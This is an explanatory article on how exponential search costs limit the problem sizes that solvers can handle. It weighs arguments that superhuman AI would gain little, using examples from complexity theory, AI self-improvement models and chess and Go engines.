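# Diminishing returns to intelligence from exponential search costs

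## How exponential cost limits the size of problem that can be solved

For many problems, each unit of added size multiplies the work of finding an answer by a fixed factor. Doubling the power of a reasoner, human or machine, to compute or think then increases the size of problem it can solve by only a small fixed amount. Some writers have concluded from this that an intelligence far above the human level would achieve little that people cannot.

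### Searching by brute force

Suppose a box has a row of switches, each either up or down. Only one setting of the whole row opens the box, and there are no clues to which. Ten switches have 2^10 = 1,024 possible settings, so someone who tries one per second gets through them all in about 17 minutes. Trying every setting takes 12 days with 20 switches, 34 years with 30, and nearly 35,000 years with 40.

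The *search space* is the set of all candidate answers, here all the settings of the row. *Brute-force search* tries candidates one after another, with no knowledge of which are more likely to succeed. Each added switch doubles the search space, so brute-force search of the box has *exponential cost*, meaning that every extra unit of size multiplies the work by the same factor, called the *base*. The box has base 2, and a row of dials with ten positions each would have base 10.

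*Solvable size* is the largest problem that a solver can finish with a given amount of time and computing power. Someone who has one day and makes one try per second can test every setting of 16 on-off switches, which takes about 18 hours. Testing 17 switches would take about 36 hours. *Computational Complexity for Physicists*, an introduction to the field, describes exponential methods as putting a hard limit on the size of problem within reach, because a problem one unit larger takes twice as long.

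How fast a search space grows depends on the kind of answer sought. *Exact Exponential Algorithms* (Fomin and Kratsch, 2010) distinguishes several kinds, including selections and orderings. If the answer is a selection from n items, there are 2^n candidates. If it is an ordering of n items, such as the order in which to visit n cities, there are n! candidates (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n). This grows faster than any exponential because the multiplier keeps rising. Adding a 21st city multiplies the number of orders by 21, and adding a 22nd multiplies it by 22. In these problems, each candidate is quick to check, and the search takes long only because there are so many.

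### The formula for solvable size

Suppose that a method costs T = a·c^n, where n is the size of the problem, c is the base and a is a constant such as the time for one try. Dividing both sides by a and taking logarithms gives the solvable size for a budget T:

n = log(T/a) / log c

Doubling T adds log 2 to the top of the fraction, so it adds log 2 / log c to solvable size, however large T was. At base 2 that is exactly one switch. At base 10 it is 0.3 of a dial, and searching one more dial requires multiplying T by ten. The constant a has a fairly small effect. Someone who needs a thousand seconds per try can search about ten fewer switches than someone who needs one second, whether they both have a day or a century.

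The table below applies the formula to a budget a million times larger. That is a generous figure for hardware alone, because Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) report in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* that spreading a calculation over many processors rarely speeds it up by more than a millionfold, even on a supercomputer. The 1.307^n row is for 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether yes-or-no values for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Jiang and Cai (2026) proved in *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* that a randomised method achieves roughly that base. For contrast, the last row shows a *polynomial* cost, which grows as a fixed power of the size.

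| Cost at size n | Effect of a budget a million times larger | New solvable size if it was 20 | New solvable size if it was 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n! | adds 4 at size 20, 1 at size 1,000 | 24 | 1,001 |
| 2^n | adds about 20 | about 40 | about 1,020 |
| 1.307^n | adds about 52 | about 72 | about 1,052 |
| n^3 | multiplies by 100 | 2,000 | 100,000 |

*Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979) compares the largest problems that different machines can solve in an hour. If a method takes n^3 steps on a problem of size n, a machine a thousand times faster can solve problems 10 times as large. If the method takes 2^n steps, the faster machine adds only 9.97 to the largest solvable size, and if it takes 3^n steps, only 6.29. The book also lists running times for a machine that takes a microsecond per step. On that machine, a method that takes 2^n steps finishes in one second at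 size 20, in 12.7 days at size 40 and in 366 centuries at size 60.

The same increase in solvable problem size can be respectable or negligible, depending on the original size. OpenDSA's *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of running a program that takes 2^n steps on a machine ten times faster. In the same amount of time, the new machine can handle a problem of size 16 if the old one could handle 13, or 1,003 if the old one could handle 1,000.

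### Faster machines add, better methods multiply

Unlike a larger budget, a better method can lower the base of the exponential. Lowering it from c to d multiplies the solvable size by log c / log d. Fomin, Grandoni and Kratsch, in *A Measure & Conquer Approach for the Analysis of Exact Algorithms*, give this as one reason to study exponential methods. Reducing the running time from 2^n to 2^(0.9n) increases the solvable size by a constant factor of about 1.11, while a faster computer adds only a small amount.

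A colouring problem shows how a method can lower a base. Take n points, some of them joined by lines, and three colours. The task is to colour every point so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Brute-force search tries all 3^n colourings. Nederlof (2026), in *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"*, explains a much better way, which goes as follows:

1. At each point, strike out one of the three colours at random.
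2. Now that every point has only two colours left, use a known polynomial method to find a valid colouring or establish that none remains.
3. If none remains, start again with fresh random choices.

If a valid colouring exists, the random choice leaves the right colour available at any one point with probability 2/3, and at all n points with probability (2/3)^n. About 1.5^n rounds are therefore enough to find a valid colouring with a probability of at least 63%, and repeating the whole run can make the probability of failure as small as desired.

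Reducing the base from 3 to 1.5 multiplies the solvable size by log 3 / log 1.5, or about 2.7. Ignoring the modest amount of computation in each round, a solver who could colour 20 points by brute force can now colour about 54. With brute force, a machine a million times faster would reach only 32, and reaching 54 would take a machine about 17 million billion times faster. The gap widens with the starting size. From 100 points, the better method reaches about 270 and the faster machine 112. The solver can also combine the two improvements. At base 1.5, a millionfold increase in computation adds 34 points, compared with about 13 at base 3.

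How much a more capable mind can do therefore depends largely on whether it is more like a faster machine or a better method. Garey and Johnson observe that most exponential methods are variations on exhaustive search, whereas polynomial methods generally come from a deeper insight into the structure of a problem. If intelligence supplies such insight, the additive rows of the table understate what it can do. But there has to be an insight to find, and for a large family of problems nobody knows how much insight can help.

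### NP-hard problems

A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, meaning in polynomial time. Nobody knows a fast method that works on every case of an NP-hard problem. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed group is easy to check because it contains only 44,850 pairs, but no known method for finding such a group is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Tens of thousands of problems convert into this one and into each other, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

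An NP-hard problem can sometimes be solved much faster than by brute force. The colouring problem above is NP-hard, and its base still came down by half. NP-hard problems do not necessarily take exponential time, either. In October 2026 Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a method for 3-SAT, also NP-hard, whose running time is *subexponential*, meaning it grows more slowly than c^n for every base c above 1. This has had no practical effect so far, because *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that methods of this type gain nothing on 3-SAT in general below about 2^6000 variables. The row for 1.307^n in the table therefore still applies to any formula that a person could write down.

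### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one method on one kind of input, and its base usually comes from the *worst case*, the hardest possible input of a given size. Garey and Johnson point out that a worst-case running time of 2^n means only that at least one input of size n takes that long. Most inputs may take far less. Their example is the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding the best plan under limits on resources, which takes exponential time in the worst case but has usually run fast in practice. They thought such exceptions were rare, and they knew of no way to predict which exponential methods would be among them.

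A published base can even overstate the worst case. Fomin and colleagues reanalysed an existing method for another NP-hard problem, choosing the fewest points in a network so that every other point has a chosen neighbour. Earlier analysis had shown that the method's running time was at most about 2^(0.850n). By measuring its progress at each step more carefully, they proved that the running time never exceeds about 2^(0.598n). The method was unchanged, but the largest problem it was guaranteed to solve in a given time grew by about 40%. The true worst case may be lower still, since the best lower bound they could prove was 2^(0.396n).

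The amounts of computation given so far are for finding an *exact* answer, which satisfies every condition or, where the task asks for the shortest or cheapest option, is the best possible. Many uses don't need an exact answer. An approximation method guarantees an answer within a stated distance of the best one, while a *heuristic* usually gives good answers but guarantees nothing. Li and colleagues surveyed 118 important computing problems and found that between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard ones can be solved in polynomial time if a guaranteed approximation is enough. The survey covers only methods with proven guarantees, so it does not measure how well heuristics do on the rest.

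Solvable size is a count of switches, cities or variables, so it does not measure how useful an answer is. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on Gwern.net, points out that the theory behind such counts does not cover usefulness or consequences. For example, the top row of the table shows an increase from 20 to 24. For a delivery firm that plans its routes by trying every order of stops, those four extra stops change almost nothing if each van makes 200 stops, but they let the firm plan the whole route if each van makes 23.

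## The argument that superhuman intelligence would gain little

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued against a "hard takeoff" in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a 2014 blog post that he later updated. In that scenario, an AI designs a more intelligent AI, which designs another in less time, until within moments the latest one is far beyond human understanding. Naam objected that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size, and that designing a mind is probably one of these problems.

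Naam's main example is chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, but the field's problems are still hard. An exact model of a molecule requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons behave. This is infeasible for more than a few electrons, so chemists use approximations. According to Naam, the computation needed for even the fastest and least accurate of these grows as the square of the problem's size. In a follow-up post, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, he added two problems that he described as exponential: the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and some cases of protein folding.

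### A mind that designs its successor

Naam illustrated the point with a calculation. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes work proportional to N², and that a designer twice as intelligent does twice as much work in the same time. A human team of intelligence 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2, which counts as 2² = 4 units of work. The AI is twice as intelligent as the team, so it can do 8 units in the same time, enough to build a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.83. The table continues the calculation.

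| Designer's intelligence | Work done in the round | Successor's intelligence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 41% |
| 2.83 | 11.3 | 3.36 | 19% |
| 3.36 | 13.5 | 3.67 | 9% |
| 3.67 | 14.7 | 3.83 | 4% |

The successors approach an intelligence of 4 but never pass it, because a designer with an intelligence of 4 does 16 units of work, just enough to build another mind as intelligent as itself. All the rounds of self-improvement together only double the first AI's intelligence.

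In the 2014 version of the post, Naam wrote that the AI could design a successor "only 70% as intelligent as itself", rather than 40% more intelligent, as in the updated version. He had divided by the square root of 2 (1/1.41 = 0.71) when he should have multiplied by it. The 70% figure could not have been right anyway, because an AI that can copy itself can always produce a successor as intelligent as itself.

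Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty of creating intelligence grows linearly or very nearly so. The size of the gain depends heavily on how close to linear the growth is. If the work grows as N^p, the same calculation gives a total increase in the first AI's intelligence by a factor of 2^(1/(p−1)). That factor is 1.4 when p is 3, 2 when p is 2, 4 when p is 1.5 and 1,024 when p is 1.1. Nobody has measured p. In a rebuttal, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, whose inputs nobody knows precisely enough to settle the answer.

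The follow-up post also covered exponential difficulty. If each added unit of intelligence multiplies the work by e (about 2.7), the first two gains are 35% and 11%, and intelligence levels off at 57% above the first AI's.

These ceilings depend on every round having the same time and the same computers. If the supply of computers doubles each round, intelligence under the square law eventually doubles each round too, because a designer with twice the intelligence and twice the computers does four times the work, which is what doubling intelligence again requires. If difficulty grows exponentially, the same doubling of computers adds only about 0.7 of a unit of intelligence per round in the long run.

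Naam's example is the chip maker Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processors to design better processors. This did not lead to a takeoff, and the time computing power took to double stayed roughly constant. But steady doubling is exponential growth, whereas the fixed-budget calculation implies that progress would have levelled off. Intel is therefore evidence against a sudden takeoff but not much evidence for a low ceiling.

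Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. If resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth approaches a straight line. Benthall gave search costs as one reason to expect rising resistance, since a system will find the easy improvements first and then have to look harder for the rest, but he did not consider this decisive.

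Naam's conclusion concerned only the speed of self-improvement. He thought that digital minds at or above the human level were possible and that their arrival would be "a big deal". His calculation does not by itself establish the broader claim that such minds would achieve little that people cannot.

### Hard problems as a limit on every machine

In a lecture, *The Myth of The Innovation Menace*, the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold (2018) applied the theory of hard problems to employment. In the 1960s, NASA still employed people with the job title "computer" to do calculations by hand. A smartwatch now adds numbers billions of times faster than they did, yet NASA employs far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it ever employed human computers. In his view, this is because every increase in computing power brings a new class of problems within reach,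 and people have to work out how to program the machines to solve them. He saw no end to this work, because theorists have proved that some problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. An article version in Scientific American, *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future*, goes further and says that people who push forward the boundary of hard problems "need never fear for lack of work".

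Faster arithmetic created jobs for people who could do what the machines could not, but the theorems don't show that this will continue. A problem that is hard for every computer is hard for people too, and people keep the work only if they are better than machines at finding ways around the difficulty. In his article, Myhrvold also praised machines for playing chess and Go at superhuman levels, and both games are hard in the sense he had in mind.

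Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, made the most general claim. He argued that fears of an all-powerful AI rest on the word "intelligence", which has no technical definition, whereas computer science defines hard problems precisely. Complexity theory classifies problems regardless of the machine or the programmer's cleverness, and there are strong theoretical reasons to doubt that anyone or anything can solve a hard problem efficiently. Such problems are everywhere, so they would limit a superintelligence just as they limit people. Adams also suggested deliberately using hard problems as barriers around AI, as cipher designers use them against eavesdroppers.

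Adams was arguing against drastic restrictions on AI, and he has a financial interest in the matter. The Milken Institute's profile *Keith Adams* lists him as a founder and general partner of Pebblebed, an early-stage venture capital firm that backs AI companies and has the essay on its website. He previously founded Facebook's AI research group.

His account of the theory is broadly accurate, but in the theory "efficiently" means in polynomial time on every possible input. The lack of an efficient method therefore doesn't determine how far a machine could outdo people on the cases that come up in practice.

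*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to everyday tasks such as scheduling a meeting, seating wedding guests, packing a suitcase and planning errands. The post points out that charts of how AI models improve with more thinking show computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal improvement requires a multiple of the computation needed for the last. This is consistent with exponential growth in search, though test scores can flatten for other reasons. The errands example supports the argument less well, because ten stops can be ordered in more than 3 million ways, and a computer that checks a million per second can try them all in about four seconds. In the comments, the author mostly agreed with critics of the argument and called complexity a soft limit.

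### The argument as a chain of premises

Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, put these arguments together as a chain of premises. In condensed form:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or harder.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than the rest.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
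5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five premises hold, a superhuman AI would make little difference. A further premise, that many small effects still add up to a small one, extends the conclusion to any number of AIs. Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows but considers each of the five premises questionable or false.

**Premise 1** depends on what counts as solving a task. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard if the solver must find the shortest route on every possible map, but someone running errands needs only a fairly short route on one map. Naam acknowledged this when he called the problem exponential "at least to find an exact solution". In his chemistry example, too, accepting inexact answers, which may be wrong, reduced the computation from a prohibitive amount to one that grows with the square of the size. Sometimes the task itself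 can be changed. Branwen gives the example of a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person. The owner can put lines or barcodes on the floor so that the robot always knows where it is.

**Premise 2** says that NP-hard tasks are solvable only at small sizes. That is true of exhaustive search and may be true of any method on the worst inputs, but other inputs can be solved at much larger sizes. Branwen quotes a 2012 paper by Rintanen about a program that turns planning problems into lists of conditions on yes-or-no variables. One problem from a planning competition became a formula with 19.89 million variables, which would give a brute-force search 2^19,890,000 candidates to check. The program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting translation time, and never had to undo a choice.

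**Premise 3** assumes that agents differ in their budgets but little in their methods. A method that lowers the base of the exponential cost multiplies the size of problem an agent can solve, so an agent that finds one can pull far ahead. Branwen also argues that specialised hardware and carefully written code can multiply this size. That is true when costs are polynomial, but it is a weak reply when they are exponential, because such speedups then add only a few units to the solvable size.

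The third premise also depends on the best people already being close to the limit, which complexity theory doesn't establish. If each added switch doubles the work, the billionfold advantage of Myhrvold's smartwatch adds about 30 switches. If a person can manage 10 switches in the time available, the watch can manage 40, but the same advantage would hardly matter to someone who could already manage 1,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, argues that if no fast method for NP-hard problems exists, that plausibly limits human brains as much as computers. To outperform people, machines would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than the human ones, not a general solution to these problems.

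Premises 4 and 5 are about how much an answer is worth. They can fail when a small lead wins the whole prize or when small gains compound.

### Tasks with no structure to exploit

The argument does not require NP-hardness. The box with 40 switches has N = 2^40 settings, about a trillion, each equally likely to be the right one, and a failed try rules out only the setting tried. A solver who tries k different settings has a k/N chance of opening the box, whatever the order. On average the search takes about N/2 tries. The most brilliant solver therefore does no better than someone who works through the settings in numerical order at the same speed.

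This version avoids most of the objections to the first three premises. A typical box is as hard to open as the hardest one, a nearly correct setting doesn't open it, and there is no better method to discover. The argument also doesn't depend on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ. It requires only that the task have no *exploitable structure*, meaning nothing that makes some candidates more likely than others or lets a single attempt rule out many of them. The only remaining way around the problem is to change the task, for instance by prising off the lid.

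The drawback is that someone has to show that a given task is like the box, and proving that the task is NP-hard is not enough. Three-colouring, for example, is NP-hard but has structure that a better method can exploit.

People disagree about how common such tasks are. A complexity theorist who replied to Branwen's essay accepted the usual objections, such as the difference between worst and average cases, as valid and well known, but argued that many problems are hard in practice and that there are also theoretical reasons for them to be hard. The theorist's examples were predicting chaotic systems, finding mathematical proofs, finding bugs in programs and scheduling an airline's flights to earn the most revenue. Airlines put great effort into scheduling, but their methods probably still miss the best schedule.

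Another reader suggested that few natural problems can be as hard as ciphers, which people design to be unsolvable. The theorist argued that natural problems can be harder, because a cipher has to be easy for anyone who holds the key. Few hard problems have that property, so a cipher's designer cannot simply pick the hardest problem available. On chaotic systems, Branwen answered that an agent may be able to control what it cannot predict. The theorist replied that some problems are intractable without being unstable, such as working out who would win from a random position in Go if both sides played perfectly.

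The theorist did not conclude that superhuman intelligence would gain little. Go is hard for people too, so a machine can beat them consistently without solving the game. On this view, hard problems prevent any machine from being all-powerful, which is Adams's point, but they do not by themselves keep its lead over people small. A small lead also requires the third premise to hold.

The table shows which premise each of nine cases tests, and where the value of the answers comes in.

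| Case | Premise tested | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | 2 | Whether an enormous search space prevents strong play |
| 3-SAT | 3 | Whether better methods add much even in the worst case |
| Travelling salesman | 2 | Whether exact answers are possible only for short lists of cities |
| Human puzzle solving | 3 | Whether people are already near the limit |
| Safes and industrial formulas | 2 | Whether large problems split into small ones |
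| Protein folding | 1 | Whether the hard version of the problem is the one that needs solving |
| Mathematical proof | 2 | Whether learned judgement can replace exhaustive search |
| Mastermind and experiments | 3 | Whether a better reasoner needs far fewer questions |
| Ciphers | 2 and 3, in the version without structure | Whether intelligence helps when designers have removed every shortcut |
| The worth of a larger solvable problem | 4 and 5 | Whether small gains in size bring small rewards |

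## Chess and Go: pruning and learned judgement

In chess and Go, the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves a player looks ahead, yet programs now beat the best people at both. The two games are therefore a test of the premise that agents can solve hard tasks only at small sizes. No program has solved either game, which would mean working out perfect play from the opening position. Strong programs skip most continuations and evaluate the rest long before the game would end.

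### Looking ahead in a game tree

A simple chess program chooses a move for White in three steps:

1. List every legal move, every reply to each of those, and so on to a depth of d moves, counting each player's turn as one move.
2. Score each position at the end of a line for how good it looks for White, for example by adding up the values of the pieces.
3. Pass the scores back. Where it is White's turn, a position takes the highest score among the positions that can follow it, because White will choose that one. Where it is Black's turn, it takes the lowest.

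The *branching factor*, b, is the average number of options at each step, about 35 in chess. An exhaustive search to depth d scores b^d end positions, so looking six moves ahead means scoring 35^6, or about 1.8 billion. A computer a million times faster would search less than four moves further in the same time.

Go is much harder to search than chess. The first two moves of a game can produce 400 different positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, where players place stones on a board of 361 points. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go (quoted in Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players, 19 years after Hut's prediction.

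### Alpha-beta pruning

*Pruning* means discarding parts of a search space without examining them. Alpha-beta pruning discards only moves that cannot change the result. Suppose White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move to White |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 7 | 5 |
| B | 3, 4, 6 | 3 |
| C | 2, 8, 9 | 2 |

The program scores all three replies to A and finds that A is worth 5. The first reply to B scores 3, so Black can hold White to 3 or less after B. That makes B worse than A whatever the other two replies score, and the program skips them. The first reply to C scores 2, so the program also skips the other two replies to C. It scores five positions instead of nine and chooses the same move as an exhaustive search.

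The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it starts with C, then tries B and A, and looks at Black's replies from the highest score to the lowest, it can never stop early, so it scores all nine positions.

Five is the minimum here because the program has to establish two things. To show that White can get at least 5, it needs one White move and every reply to it (5, 6 and 7). To show that White cannot get more, it needs one good reply to every White move (5, 3 and 2). The position that scores 5 serves both purposes, which leaves 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. With b options at every turn and a depth of d, the same reasoning gives a minimum of

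b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

end positions, where the brackets round d/2 up and down. The Chessprogramming wiki credits this result to Michael Levin in 1961. For six moves of chess it comes to 85,749, instead of 1.8 billion.

The *effective branching factor* of a search is the branching factor at which an exhaustive search to the same depth would examine the same number of positions. Here it is 6.6, because 6.6^6 is about 85,000. As the search gets deeper, it falls towards the square root of 35, about 5.9. Reducing the branching factor to its square root doubles the depth a program can search with the same number of positions, so alpha-beta pruning lets it look up to twice as far ahead. The 1.8 billion positions that an exhaustive search needs for six moves are almost enough for eleven moves with alpha-beta pruning.

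These figures assume that the program always tries the best move first, but a program that knew the best move would have no need to search. In practice, programs guess the best move by searching one move deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the move that came out best in the previous round. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) measured how well this worked in tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. When a move allowed the program to stop searching a position early, it was the first move tried more than 90% of the time in deeply searched positions, and about 90% of the time near the ends of the lines (75% in Othello). Earlier measurements of four chess programs found that they searched between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum. Even searching 2.2 times the minimum reduces the depth a program can reach by less than half a move.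 The figures make programs look somewhat more efficient than they are, because programs come closer to the minimum at odd depths than at even ones.

Chess programs also use less reliable pruning rules, which save a great deal of work but can discard the best move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes several such rules in Stockfish, a leading chess program. Under one of them, the program stops searching a position if a player would be doing well enough even after skipping a turn, on the assumption that making a move is nearly always better than passing.

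Alpha-beta pruning alone does not make Go manageable. With about 360 options per turn, a search six moves deep still has to score over 90 million positions, even if it always examines the best moves first.

### Learned evaluation

How well a program plays also depends on how accurately it scores the positions where its search stops. With perfect scores, it would need to look only one move ahead. For decades, programmers wrote the scoring rules by hand, with grandmasters' help, and tuned the weights for factors such as pieces, pawn structure and king safety. A *learned evaluation* is a judgement of how promising a candidate is, based on data or practice rather than hand-written rules.

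AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, uses a neural network with two outputs. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability, and the *value* estimates the result of the game from the current position. The policy makes the search narrower, and the value makes it shallower by replacing the moves that would have followed with an estimate. If only three moves per turn look plausible, a search six moves deep has 3^6 = 729 end positions whether the rules allow 35 moves per turn or 360, which is why this approach transfers so well to Go.

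The search consists of many short simulated lines of play from the current position. At each step, AlphaZero favours moves that have a high probability under the policy, have led to good values so far, and have had few visits. Because of the last condition, the search may still explore moves that the policy underrates. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates the position's value, and AlphaZero includes that estimate in the average for every move that led there. After the search, AlphaZero plays the move it has visited most, or chooses a move at random in proportion to the visits.

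AlphaZero starts from random play, with no knowledge except the rules. It plays against itself, and after each game the training procedure adjusts the network so that its value estimates move closer to the actual results and its move probabilities move closer to the choices the search made. A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better choices to imitate.

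In 2017 AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. In a match of 100 games at a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Even with perfect move ordering, an alpha-beta search that examines 875 times as many positions looks less than four moves further ahead, and AlphaZero's better judgement more than made up for that. Position counts don't measure computing power, though, and each evaluation by AlphaZero's network takes far more arithmetic than a handwritten formula. AlphaZero ran on four specialised chips, while Stockfish had 64 ordinary processor threads. Another 5,000 specialised chips had generated AlphaZero's practice games.

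Learned evaluation works only if experience of some cases helps in judging others. It does in chess, because positions with similar features tend to have similar prospects. The same holds, to some extent, for unfinished mathematical proofs. It does not hold for the box of switches, so a network would learn nothing from practising on it.

### What Elo ratings measure

Chess players and programs have *Elo ratings*, which rise when a player scores better than expected and fall when a player scores worse. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the standard formula predicts that the stronger player will score 10^(D/400) points for every point the weaker one scores. A rating lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, and ratings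 from separate groups of players are not strictly comparable.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used these ratings to test how well a program could play by judgement alone, without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15 billion evaluations, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish 24 years. They then trained a network to predict the evaluations. The network chooses a move by scoring every legal move and playing the one with the highest score, without considering the opponent's replies.

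The network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Memorization cannot explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The network had learned a good approximation of what Stockfish finds by searching. This still required search, but only once, before the first game, and the network could then use the results in every position.

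Search still helped a great deal. Ruoss and colleagues also tested the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In their tournament, it was rated 2418 using only its value estimates and 2858 with 400 simulated lines per move. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with that 440-point lead is expected to score about 93% of the available points.

### How the strongest engines divide the work

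Stockfish, today's strongest chess program, combines the two approaches. It still uses alpha-beta search, but version 16.1 removed the last of its handwritten evaluation, and it now evaluates positions entirely with small neural networks that run quickly on ordinary processors. Leela uses a much larger, slower network and examines far fewer positions.

Stockfish has done better than Leela so far. It beat Leela 57.5 to 42.5 in the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, and beat a newcomer, Reckless, 59 to 41 in the 2026 final, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. But the developers trained the small network in Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored. Leela's large network is too slow to run millions of times per second, so they transferred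 as much of its judgement as they could into a network that is fast enough.

More search does not always make up for missing judgement. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report from the Leela project, describes a game in which Leela had a lost position against Stockfish but built a *fortress*, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish still rated its advantage at +7 after searching 11 billion positions. Its score stayed above +3, which normally means a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves, but the game was a draw. Search handles fortresses badly because the attacker always has more moves to try, and the program cannot search deep enough to establish that none of them works. A player who recognises the pattern can judge the same position easily.

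### Computing power and playing strength

Thompson, Ge and Manso estimated computing power's contribution to improved results in five fields. Their chess data run from a 1957 program that could barely play to the leading programs of 2019, and their Go data start in 1990. They measured computing power in positions examined per second for chess and in arithmetic operations per second for Go. They then fitted a straight line to the ratings as a function of the logarithm of computing power.

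| Field | Effect of ten times the computing power | Data points | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 more points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | drilling success rises by 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

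They concluded that all five fields had needed exponential growth in computing power to improve linearly. They expect progress to slow if computing power stops getting cheaper.

The chess slope agrees well with an estimate by the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 points.

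The 88% means that the programs lie close to the line, with a typical error of 180 points, not that 88% of the progress would have happened with the software of 1957. Computers and software improved over the same decades, so when computing power is the only explanatory variable, its estimated effect includes any software progress that kept pace with it. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that computing power's contribution includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

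Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. A common check is to compare changes instead of levels, in this case whether larger jumps in computing power went with larger jumps in rating. In chess, the slope then falls from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55, and computing power explains only 3% of the variation. The relationship is stronger in Go, where the slope is 209 points and computing power explains 24% of the variation. Thompson and colleagues call this a strenuous test because it gives programmers no time to adapt to new hardware, and they base their causal claim mainly on experiments by engineers in each field. A given chess program almost certainly plays better on a faster machine, but the regression is only weak evidence of how much of the improvement in ratings came from hardware and how much from software.

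### Whether the returns diminish

A fixed Elo gain for every tenfold increase in computing power looks like a clear case of diminishing returns partly because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Adding 242 points multiplies a player's odds, meaning the points scored for each point conceded, by 10^(242/400), or about four. If the line is right, the odds grow roughly as computing power raised to the power of 0.6.

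In the table, a program starts equal in strength to its opponent, then gets more computing power while the opponent stays the same. The depth column applies to alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering.

| Computing power | Extra moves of depth | Elo lead | Points scored per point conceded | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 242 | 4 | 80% |
| 100 | 2.6 | 484 | 16 | 94% |
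| 1,000 | 3.9 | 726 | 65 | 98.5% |

How sharply returns diminish depends on the column. Depth is the closest measure of solvable size, and it grows by a small fixed amount for each tenfold increase in computing power, as the formula for exponential cost predicts. The odds grow much faster, but they also show diminishing returns in the economist's sense, because doubling the computing power raises them by only about 52%. The expected score flattens quickly because it cannot exceed 100%.

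In chess, seeing 1.3 moves further than an otherwise equal opponent is enough to win 80% of the points, so being able to solve slightly larger problems does not always mean getting only slightly better results.

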